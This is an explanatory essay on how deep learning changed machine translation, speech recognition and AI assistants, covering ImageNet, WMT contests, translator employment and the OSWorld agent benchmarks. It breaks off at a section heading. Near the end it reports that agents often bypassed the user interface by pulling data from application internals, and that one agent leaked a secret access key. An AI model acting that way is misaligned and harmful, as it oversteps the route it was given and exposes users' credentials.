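# What deep learning has changed in translation, assistants, search, health, science and transport, and what this suggests about sudden jumps in AI capability

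## What is deep learning, and what counts as a sudden shift?

Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by running an automatic procedure over examples rather than by hand. In *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, Parloff (2016) traces the idea to the 1950s and many of the key algorithms to the 1980s and 1990s. Practical success came much later. Since about 2012, deep learning has replaced or joined older methods in machine translation, speech recognition, web search, medical imaging, protein structure prediction, weather forecasting and driving. The chatbots of the 2020s also use it.

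Much of this looked abrupt from the outside, and people now cite it to argue that AI may soon leap again. Whether the history supports them depends on what "sudden" means and on whether the claim is about the systems' performance, the number of people using them, or their effects on the wider world.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is built from units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes on the result, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a photograph, the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer gives one number for each category, such as "leopard" or "grille". The tutorial *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) uses a toy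 network with 42 weights and 10 biases, while the network that won the best-known image contest in 2012 had 60 million weights and biases.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training then goes in a loop. Engineers run examples with known answers through the network and compute a single number for how wrong the outputs are, for instance the sum of the squared differences from the right answers, which is zero only if every example comes out exactly right. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the last layer and finds, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

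$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. This is gradient descent, and training consists mostly of repeating it over a large set of examples.

The loop produces detectors that nobody specified. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the method, used pictures of birds to explain this to Parloff. Units in the first layer respond to edges, units in the next to corners where two edges meet (a beak, perhaps), and units further up to edges arranged in a circle (a head). A unit higher still may respond to a beak-like angle close to a head-like circle, which is decent evidence of a bird.

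A network with enough weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Researchers call this overfitting, and it is why they judge a network on examples kept out of training.

Older systems learned from data as well, but only in their final stage. Specialists first designed "features", recipes for turning an image into a list of measurements, such as the directions of edges around a point or the local texture. A fairly simple statistical classifier then learned to sort the lists. Several teams describe their handmade methods on the 2012 results page of the ImageNet contest. In a side event on dog breeds, a team from Jena located dogs' heads by searching each photograph for three circles in a triangle, representing two eyes and a nose. The team noted that this failed on dark fur, in bad light, and when the head was out of the picture. In other branches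 of AI, specialists wrote logical rules by hand. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, gives the example of Cyc, a project to enter millions of pieces of human knowledge by hand, which took enormous labour and made little progress on getting machines to learn.

### Why one method spread across so many fields

The training loop isn't specific to images. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, described deep learning to Parloff as "A to B mappings", such as from audio to a transcript or from an email to a spam verdict. A field can use the same method if it can collect enough pairs of A and B and measure how wrong an answer is, and an improvement found in one field often carries over to others. The hardware carries over too, because nearly all the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying tables of numbers. A chip that does this quickly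 is as useful for speech as for protein chemistry. Graphics chips, built for video games, turned out to do it well.

Deep learning needed far more computing power than even its believers expected. Dean, who went on to lead Google's AI research, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training networks with 64 processors instead of one, convinced that this would open up more interesting problems. He later estimated that the method needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and such machines began to appear around 2008. The method existed before the chips and data it needed. This matters for any argument about suddenness because a field can look stagnant for twenty years while an input it depends on grows steadily.

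Large language models apply the recipe to text. A is a stretch of writing, and B is the word or fragment of a word that comes next. The text itself supplies B, so nobody has to label the data. In 2016 Parloff reported that almost all commercial deep learning relied on labelled data and that learning without labels remained unsolved. Predicting the next word turned out to be a way around the need for labels. After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Most such models use the transformer, a network design that came out of research on machine translation. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal.

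### Benchmarks, and what they leave out

Researchers measure this progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest that its organisers ran every year from 2010, using part of the collection. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The programs then had to label at least 100,000 new photographs whose correct labels the organisers held back. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its answer counted as wrong only if all five were wrong.

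"Human level" on ImageNet depends heavily on who is tested. In Russakovsky and colleagues' test, a person who had practised on the categories got 5.1% wrong. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people who tried it without training got between 11% and 26% wrong. Benchmarks also become less useful as scores improve. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the image-labelling contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

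The larger limitation is that a benchmark measures only capability, meaning what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is how widely people use the capability in practice, and consequence is what that use changes, in jobs, prices, health, traffic or discoveries. In phone photo search, for example, the capability is picking out the dogs among ten thousand snapshots, and adoption is how many phone owners ever search for "dog". The consequence is the difference this makes to their lives, which is probably a few minutes saved and the occasional picture found. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu all offered such a feature by 2016, so the capability reached the public within about four years, but that does not mean much changed. In medicine or driving, the gaps between the three can be much larger, and a jump in capability need not produce a jump in adoption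 or consequence.

### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is progress that arrives far earlier than the previous trend implied. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. If a quantity has doubled every year for a decade and doubles again, the latest increase may be enormous, but it was predictable from the trend.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on how AI might develop, turned this into a number. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with a continuation of the old trend and expresses the surplus in years:

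$$\text{years early} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value expected from the old trend}}{\text{old yearly rate of progress}}$$

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a sudden jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represents. A jump of ten to a hundred years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of a hundred years or more is large. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 today, so a new record of 800 is 190 units above the trend. That is 95 years of progress at the old rate, a moderate discontinuity. The researchers call a discontinuity "robust" if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful.

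Because jumps are measured in years of expected progress, a modest gain can count as a century of progress in a slow field, while a fast field needs a very large gain to register a jump. Where performance doubles every year, a result must be about a thousand times better than expected (two multiplied by itself ten times) to count as ten years early. So the absence of discontinuities in a fast-moving field offers little reassurance to anyone worried that change will come too quickly to prepare for.

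### AlexNet, worked through

The obvious candidate for a jump in deep learning is the ImageNet contest of 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet, which they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics chips. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's was 16.4%, while the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%.

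From 2010 to 2011 the error fell by 2.4 percentage points. Another year at that pace would have brought it to 23.4%. AlexNet's error was 7.0 points lower than that, equal to 2.9 years of progress at the earlier pace. Percentage points may be the wrong scale, though, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation using the logarithm of the error, which treats equal proportional cuts as equal progress, and using one divided by the error.

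| Scale | Error expected in 2012 | AlexNet | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 23.4% | 16.4% | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error | 23.6% | 16.4% | 4.1 |
| One divided by the error | 23.8% | 16.4% | 5.7 |

None of these reaches ten years. AlexNet's other 2012 entry, which used extra training data and had a 15.3% error rate, doesn't either. Measured in percentage points, it was 3.4 years early.

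These figures are all uncertain. The "old trend" is a line through two points, the minimum that the method allows, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Had the 2011 winner scored 27.2% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would come out 9.8 years early on the first scale and nearly 18 on the last. The test also changed. The organisers swapped 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog. However, the Toronto team also ran its network on the unchanged 2010 test. The best results on that test were 28.2% in the 2010 contest, 25.7% in work published the following year, and 17.0% for the network, which makes it 2.5 years early. This suggests that the changing categories probably did not distort the answer much, but the short record is a worse problem that no check can remove.

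The years after 2012 are more informative than the jump itself. Between 2010 and 2011 the winning error fell by about 9% in relative terms. AlexNet cut it by 36%, and the next three winners cut it by 29%, 43% and 47%, down to 3.57% in 2015. These figures suggest that 2012 was mainly the start of a faster pace. Someone who extended the trend from 2012 through 2014 would have predicted an error of about 4.3% for 2015, below the practised human's 5.1%. Progress was fast but continuous, and the Toronto team had more or less predicted it, writing in its paper that the results should improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets.

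Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, because of a result that was perhaps three to six years ahead of schedule. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep networks. Google hired Hinton and his two students. It had two deep learning projects in 2012 and, by a spokesperson's count, more than 1,000 by 2016.

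## How did machine translation change, and what happened to translators?

Machine translation has changed its basic method twice since the early 2000s. Google Translate launched in 2006 with a statistical system, and Google began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. By 2025 almost every team in the field's main contest used a large language model. Each change improved scores on the tests used at the time. It is harder to say how close the systems came to professional quality, and how much of translators' work they took over.

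### From phrase tables to a single network

A statistical system learned from texts that people had already translated, such as the proceedings of parliaments. It compiled a huge table of short phrases with their likely counterparts and a probability for each. To translate "She drinks red wine" into Spanish, it cut the sentence into pieces, looked up each piece ("red wine" might give "vino tinto"), tried different orders, and kept the combination with the best score. In its classic form the method searches for

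$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \; P(s \mid t)\,P(t)$$

where $s$ is the source sentence and $t$ a candidate translation. The phrase table supplies the first factor, which measures how well the candidate accounts for the source. The second measures how natural the candidate is as Spanish, judged by how often its short word sequences occur in Spanish text. The weakness was that everything happened within a few words. If a verb's form depended on a noun ten words earlier, the system usually had no way to connect them.

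In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google replaced this machinery with one neural network in two parts. An encoder processes the source sentence word by word and compresses it into a vector, a long list of numbers. A decoder produces the translation from that vector, one word at a time. On a standard English–French test their networks scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. An ordinary phrase-based system scored 33.3, but the best existing system scored 37.0.

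So the new method was at first worse than the best version of the old one. Google's 2016 system scored about 41 on the same test, and the first transformer scored 41.8 in 2017. Neural systems had gained seven points in three years. The switch was sudden for users of Google Translate, but researchers had already watched neural systems catch up with the old method and overtake it.

### Attention, on a sentence of four words

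The 2014 encoder compressed every sentence into a vector of the same size, and quality tended to fall on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio proposed a remedy, now called attention, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their encoder keeps a separate vector for each source word, which also carries information about the word's neighbours. At each step, the decoder uses a different mixture of these vectors.

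Suppose that, in the "She drinks red wine" example, the decoder has already produced "Ella bebe". A small network compares the decoder's current state, which is also a vector, with the vector of each English word and scores each word's relevance to the next Spanish word. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | She | drinks | red | wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
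| Exponential of the score | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| Weight | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

Taking exponentials makes every number positive and stretches the differences. Dividing each by their total (65.7) gives weights that add up to one. The decoder then receives the weighted average of the four word vectors:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\text{score}_j}}{\sum_k e^{\text{score}_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

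Here $h_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th English word, $\alpha_j$ its weight, and $c$ the mixture. With 83% of the weight on "wine", the most probable next word is "vino", even though "wine" comes last in English. The state then changes, the network computes new scores, and most of the weight shifts to "red". Some stays on "wine", which matters because Spanish speakers call red wine "tinto", not "rojo". Nobody labels which words correspond. The training loop adjusts the scoring network along with everything else, because good weights lead to fewer wrong words.

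Google built attention into its translation product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that the new system reduced errors by an average of 60% compared with the phrase-based one. People rated translations from 0 to 6, and the reduction in errors was the share of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed about 60% of the gap. The raters saw isolated, fairly simple sentences, which probably made both systems look better than they were.

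A year later Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier networks had to process a sentence in sequence, so the chip could not start on the fourth word until it had finished the third. The transformer applies attention within the sentence too, and during training it handles all the words at once. It computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables holding these vectors for every word, and $d$ is the length of a key, the calculation is

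$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The softmax is the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in the table. When the query of "red" matches the key of "wine", the new vector for "red" includes information about wine before the decoder produces any Spanish words. Training the largest model took three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

Large language models, most of which are transformers, can translate an entire document on request, and users can include a glossary or a note on how formal to be. But some models handle whole documents badly. In the 2025 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the organisers first asked each language model to translate full documents. Where a model failed or lost the paragraph breaks, they split the document into paragraphs. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25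 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material without this splitting, Claude 4 68%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 27%. Translating the main test set into and out of all the contest's languages with GPT-4.1 cost about $32, which is what a translator charging ten cents a word would bill for about 320 words.

### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between bilingual raters' scores for machine and human translations of the same test set. Their system met this standard on a set of news sentences from the 2017 WMT contest. The claim covered only news translated from Chinese to English, though the headlines made it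 sound broader.

Two replies appeared within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with a human translation. When judging which version conveyed the meaning better, the raters had no significant preference if they saw single sentences, but preferred the human version if they saw whole documents. This makes sense, because a reader can't tell from a single sentence that a name has been translated in two different ways or that a pronoun points to the wrong person. On fluency, the raters preferred the human version in both conditions.

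*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way, 2018) reported another problem with the test. About half of the Chinese "source" texts were originally written in English and had been translated into Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate back into English. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-professional raters did.

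Both replies showed that the test was not sensitive enough to detect the remaining difference between machine and human translation, because it used non-professional judges and isolated sentences, some of which were themselves translations. They did not show that the system was poor. WMT has since moved to original texts and whole documents, so its later results are a better guide.

### What WMT's judges have found since

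The 2025 contest was the most demanding up to then. Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the rest from language models and online services. All but one of the teams used a generative language model in some form. To make the test harder, the organisers used a program that estimates how badly systems are likely to translate a text, based only on the source, and kept the most difficult news, speech and social media texts. For half of the 30 language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors and scored the translations.

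Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The organisers also bought human translations from professional agencies, which reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. Their ranking varied widely by language. For English to Icelandic, the human translation was alone in the top group and beat Gemini by 20 points on a 100-point scale, but for English to Serbian it was in the fourth group.

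An agency translation isn't the best that a person can do, though. Different agencies worked on different languages, which probably explains some of the variation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined WMT contests in which annotators had also checked the human translations. They had marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair. The human version ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three, coming second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. The languages, texts and raters changed from year to year, so this drop isn't clear evidence of a tipping point, and on the harder texts of 2025 the human versions again did well in several languages.

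Speech was the hardest material in 2025, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Literary texts were the easiest, but this is weak evidence of how well the systems translate novels, because the English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site and the organisers had not filtered the literary texts for difficulty.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to which systems were best. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), published before the human ratings were ready, warned that such scores may favour systems that generate several translations and keep the one that scores highest on an automatic measure. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower than the best systems. *In the Blind* (2026) gives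 another example, in which the candidate translation of a film dialogue into Kazakh that scored best on all three automatic measures was actually in fluent Russian.

Human ratings are also inconsistent. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared repeated ratings of the same translations and found agreement between people well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was worst on minor errors, which increasingly separate the leading systems. Averages over many texts can still reveal a 20-point lead, but a one-point lead, or a claim of parity based on finding no significant difference, deserves much less trust.

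WMT (2026) planned to have people judge practically every system in the 2026 contest, so that automatic scores would no longer decide which ones to drop. It also encouraged translators preparing the reference versions to start from machine output, and left many language pairs without a human version. The conference programme, reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes several entries that combine multiple models as agents, with some drafting and others checking. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which used a language model as the judge, gives early, weak evidence of the human contribution. Human-corrected machine translations had an average rank of 1.3 across the language pairs, the best of any entry, while translations people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may simply prefer wording that stays close to the source, as corrected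 machine output tends to do, and nobody can rule that out without human ratings.

### Rare languages and texts where mistakes are costly

Translation systems learn from existing text, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little of it, but coverage has improved fast. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) describes a model that handles 102 languages, up from 38 for its predecessor. For 64 less common languages paired with English, the average quality score rose from 68 to 93 out of 100.

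However, those scores came from language models, which are less reliable judges of exactly these languages. The WMT25 organisers refused to grade their human translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai automatically, because nobody had established that the measures work for those languages. Human raters also agree with one another less on rare languages. In Tencent's report, one automatic judging method gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 points for translation between Mandarin and languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur, while another gave it 72. Both put it well ahead of Microsoft's translation service, which scored 56 and 51. The gap between the best models and an ordinary commercial service is probably real, but the absolute scores are weak evidence of whether a Tibetan reader could rely on the result.

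Machine translations between common languages are usually fluent but occasionally contain a serious error. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Khoong and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on instructions that an American emergency department had given patients to take home. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm. Today's models are much better than the 2019 system, so these rates are out of date.

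This type of error still occurs. When the Hunyuan team checked 5,000 translations of real-world texts by its previous model, 21% left something out or added something. The new model cuts that share by 74%, to about one translation in eighteen. Such errors hardly matter in a restaurant menu, but in a consent form or an asylum statement, one missing "not" can reverse the meaning, and a reader who doesn't know the source language has no way to notice. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical texts in health care.

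### What happened to translators

Nobody would have paid a translator for much of the text that people put through Google Translate, so some of the benefits came without taking work from translators. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that the introduction of automatic translation on eBay raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. The study's design is fairly convincing, because eBay introduced the tool for particular languages at a known date, which made it possible to compare trade that the tool affected with trade that it didn't.

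The main change in paid translators' daily work has been the move to post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. Randomised experiments show that drafts help. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013), professionals translated into Arabic, French and German with and without a machine draft. The drafts made them faster and improved the quality of their translations, even though the systems of the time were statistical. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators had help from language models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model made them 12.3% faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

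Random assignment makes these the strongest designs for showing cause, but Merali set the pay in his experiment. In the market, a client who knows that a machine has done the first draft can offer less per word, and a translator who works twice as fast for half the rate earns the same as before. Experiments of this kind also can't show how many clients will stop hiring translators.

Google switched languages to its neural translation system at different times in 2016 and 2017. In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2023) used these staggered dates to compare paid translation jobs on a large online freelance platform before and after the switch. They found that the number of jobs fell where the neural system had arrived. Anything that hit all translators at once, such as a recession, would affect both sides of the comparison and so would not explain the difference.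 This is good evidence that machine translation replaced some human work, at least in the cheap and fast part of the market where online freelancers compete.

In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023 that differed in how much people used Google Translate. For each extra percentage point that use rose, transl

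employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created over the period, which is different from 28,000 translators losing their jobs. The design is weaker than a staggered launch, because areas that adopted Google Translate early may also differ in immigration, local industries or other things that affect demand for translators. Nearly all of the period was before ChatGPT, so the estimate mostly concerns an older and worse technology.

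Translators' accounts of the newer tools are gloomier. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. The survey can't establish cause, and people who have lost work have more reason to respond, but it does cover freelance fees, which job counts leave out.

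Official figures show a slowdown but no collapse. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 75,000 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2024, with median pay of about $59,000 a year. The job count has changed less than the bureau's outlook, which fell from projected growth of 24% for the decade from 2020 to 2% for the decade from 2024. The bureau groups translators with interpreters, who work in courtrooms and hospitals and face different competition, so steady demand for interpreting could mask a fall in written translation. The job count also wouldn't change if translators kept their jobs but now corrected machine drafts at a lower rate.

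## How did voice assistants become general assistants?

Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 and Google released Assistant in 2016. All three carried out short spoken commands, such as setting a timer or giving the weather forecast. Speech recognition improved greatly over the following years, but the assistants gained new abilities slowly because responding to the words was harder than recognizing them. Large language models made responding easier, which became obvious with ChatGPT, launched in November 2022 as a text-only product.

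### Turning sound into words

Researchers score speech recognition by its word error rate. They line up the system's transcript with a careful human one, count the words that the system swapped ($S$), dropped ($D$) or added ($I$), and divide by the number of words in the human version ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If someone says "wake me at seven on Friday" and the transcript reads "wake me at eleven Friday", one of the six words is wrong and another is missing, so the word error rate is 33%. Both errors count equally, although only changing "seven" to "eleven" would set the alarm for the wrong time.

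Until about 2010, a typical speech recogniser cut the recording into slices of about ten milliseconds and used a statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, to estimate which speech sound each slice came from. A second model estimated how likely one sound was to follow another, and a third favoured plausible sentences, as in statistical translation. Deep networks at first replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft reported in 2011 that this change cut the word error rate on a set of recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%, and by 2012 several large laboratories had similar results. Networks could use more of the surrounding sound than Gaussian mixtures could. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes an IBM system that takes in 21 slices at a time, about a fifth of a second, and gives a probability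 for each of 32,000 variants of speech sounds. Networks later also did much of the work of choosing plausible sentences.

As in translation, a claim of human parity soon followed. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, a set of phone calls between strangers, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. Microsoft measured the human rate by adding the test recordings, without comment, to a weekly batch for a commercial transcription firm. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the system's lead of 0.1 percentage points amounts to about 21 words.

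IBM repeated the human measurement with three transcribers, who listened to the recordings several times, and a fourth who checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's system. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so the systems had already learned from their voices. Microsoft had matched transcribers working at their normal commercial pace, but careful listeners were still far better on casual speech.

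The speech recognition error rate on the Switchboard benchmark fell in several large steps within a few years, from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. These steps did little to improve what an assistant could do with the words once it had recognized them.

### A fixed list of requests

The early assistants handled a transcript in three stages. A classifier picked one "intent" from a fixed list, another component found the words that filled that intent's "slots", and a function engineers had written for that intent ran with those values. "Wake me at seven on Friday" becomes the intent *set alarm*, with "seven" in the time slot and "Friday" in the day slot. This method was fast, needed little computation, and handled the same request the same way every time. Outside developers could add intents, and Alexa had more than 100,000 such "skills" by 2019, though users often had to remember a skill's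 name to reach it.

The request "Move my dinner with Ana to after my last meeting on Thursday, and let her know" causes problems even if the recogniser gets every word right. The list contains *move event* and *send message*, but the classifier must choose one. If it chooses *move event*, "dinner with Ana" fits the event slot, but the slot for the new time needs a time of day, and "after my last meeting on Thursday" isn't one. The software would have to search the calendar, find when the last meeting ends and put that time into the slot, and nobody has written the code to do this. "Let her know" then needs the other intent, Ana's phone number and a message containing the new time. The software will probably ask the user to repeat the time or show a page of web links.

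Engineers could write a special function for this sentence, but not for every combination of functions. An assistant with 200 functions has 40,000 ordered pairs and eight million ordered triples. Halving the word error rate would not help with this sentence, because the transcript was already perfect.

### Following instructions and using tools

A language model trained only to predict text is an awkward assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained the model on good answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network to give the preferred answer the higher score by minimising

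$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where $r$ is an answer's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 0, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the wrong way round, it is 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores. Raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

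Such a model can discuss moving a dinner, but it needs tools to actually do it. Developers provide these as a written list of functions with descriptions. When the model writes a call to one of them, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For Ana's dinner, it might search Thursday's calendar, find that the last meeting ends at 18:30, move the dinner to 19:00 and send a message with the new time.

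A tool call looks a lot like an old intent with its slots filled, but developers no longer need to foresee the sequence of calls, because the model works out each one from the request and all the results so far. This introduces a new kind of mistake, since a model may carry out a request incorrectly, for example by messaging the wrong Ana, when the old assistant would have given up. Where no suitable function exists, some agents can operate the screen directly, taking screenshots as input and producing mouse clicks and keystrokes.

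### An expense claim, step by step

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file a travel expense claim through an old web portal. The table lists the main steps of this task, with errors that the researchers saw or tested for in this task and similar ones.

| Step | Where errors enter |
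|---|---|
| Read the expense rules in a guide | A rule drops out of the agent's working notes hundreds of actions later |
| Match receipts in the email account with bank charges | An inexact amount goes into the form |
| Find the employee's details in an earlier report | The request doesn't mention the report, so the agent may not look there |
| Take account of an email that arrives midway | The agent carries on with the old information |
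| Ask the user about conflicting evidence | The agent guesses |
| Check the claim and submit it | The agent submits without a proper check |

Claude Opus 4.7 still had much of the evidence when it reached the portal, but it had lost exact details of the daily allowance and attachments by the time it submitted the claim. Agents rarely repaired such mistakes, and spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. They also struggled with some things that are trivial for people. In a booking task, a pop-up window kept moving, so when the agent clicked where its screenshot showed the close button, the button was no longer there.

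### Full completion and partial credit

Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), published two months later, added results for a model with more than a trillion weights.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
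| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

The top two are nearly tied, since 0.6 percentage points is less than one task out of 108. The gap between the columns matters more. If an agent had an independent 55% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete a whole task about once in ten million attempts. The best agents complete one in five, so they must get some workflows almost entirely right and others badly wrong. The full-completion column is the relevant one for someone who wants an expense claim filed, because a claim that is 55% right may take longer to fix than to do from scratch.

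Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But task length predicts failure less well for these tasks than for the software tasks researchers use to measure time horizons, because agents also failed many tasks that people find quick and easy.

Models do much better on the original OSWorld benchmark. Its tasks take people about two minutes, and when it appeared in 2024 the best model completed about 12% of them, against 72% for people. In March 2026, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, GPT-5.4 passed the human score with 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. Much of this jump was OpenAI catching up, since Anthropic had already reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control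 directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.4% by June. Digitalic also relays objections from the research group Epoch AI, including that agents can do about 15% of the tasks from a text terminal without using the graphical interface.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used more than 2,800 subgoals to check intermediate steps as well as the end result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld. Mistakes across models included misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the goal.

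Newer scores on OSWorld 2.0 aren't always directly comparable because test sets differ. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses only 82 of the 108 tasks. Stronger models have come out since the original tests in June 2026, so the best agents can probably now complete more than one task in five.

A user would care how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. In about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the user interface, for instance by pulling data directly from an application's internals. One agent uploaded a code project as requested but leaked a secret access key with it.

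### From 100 million to 1.2 billion users

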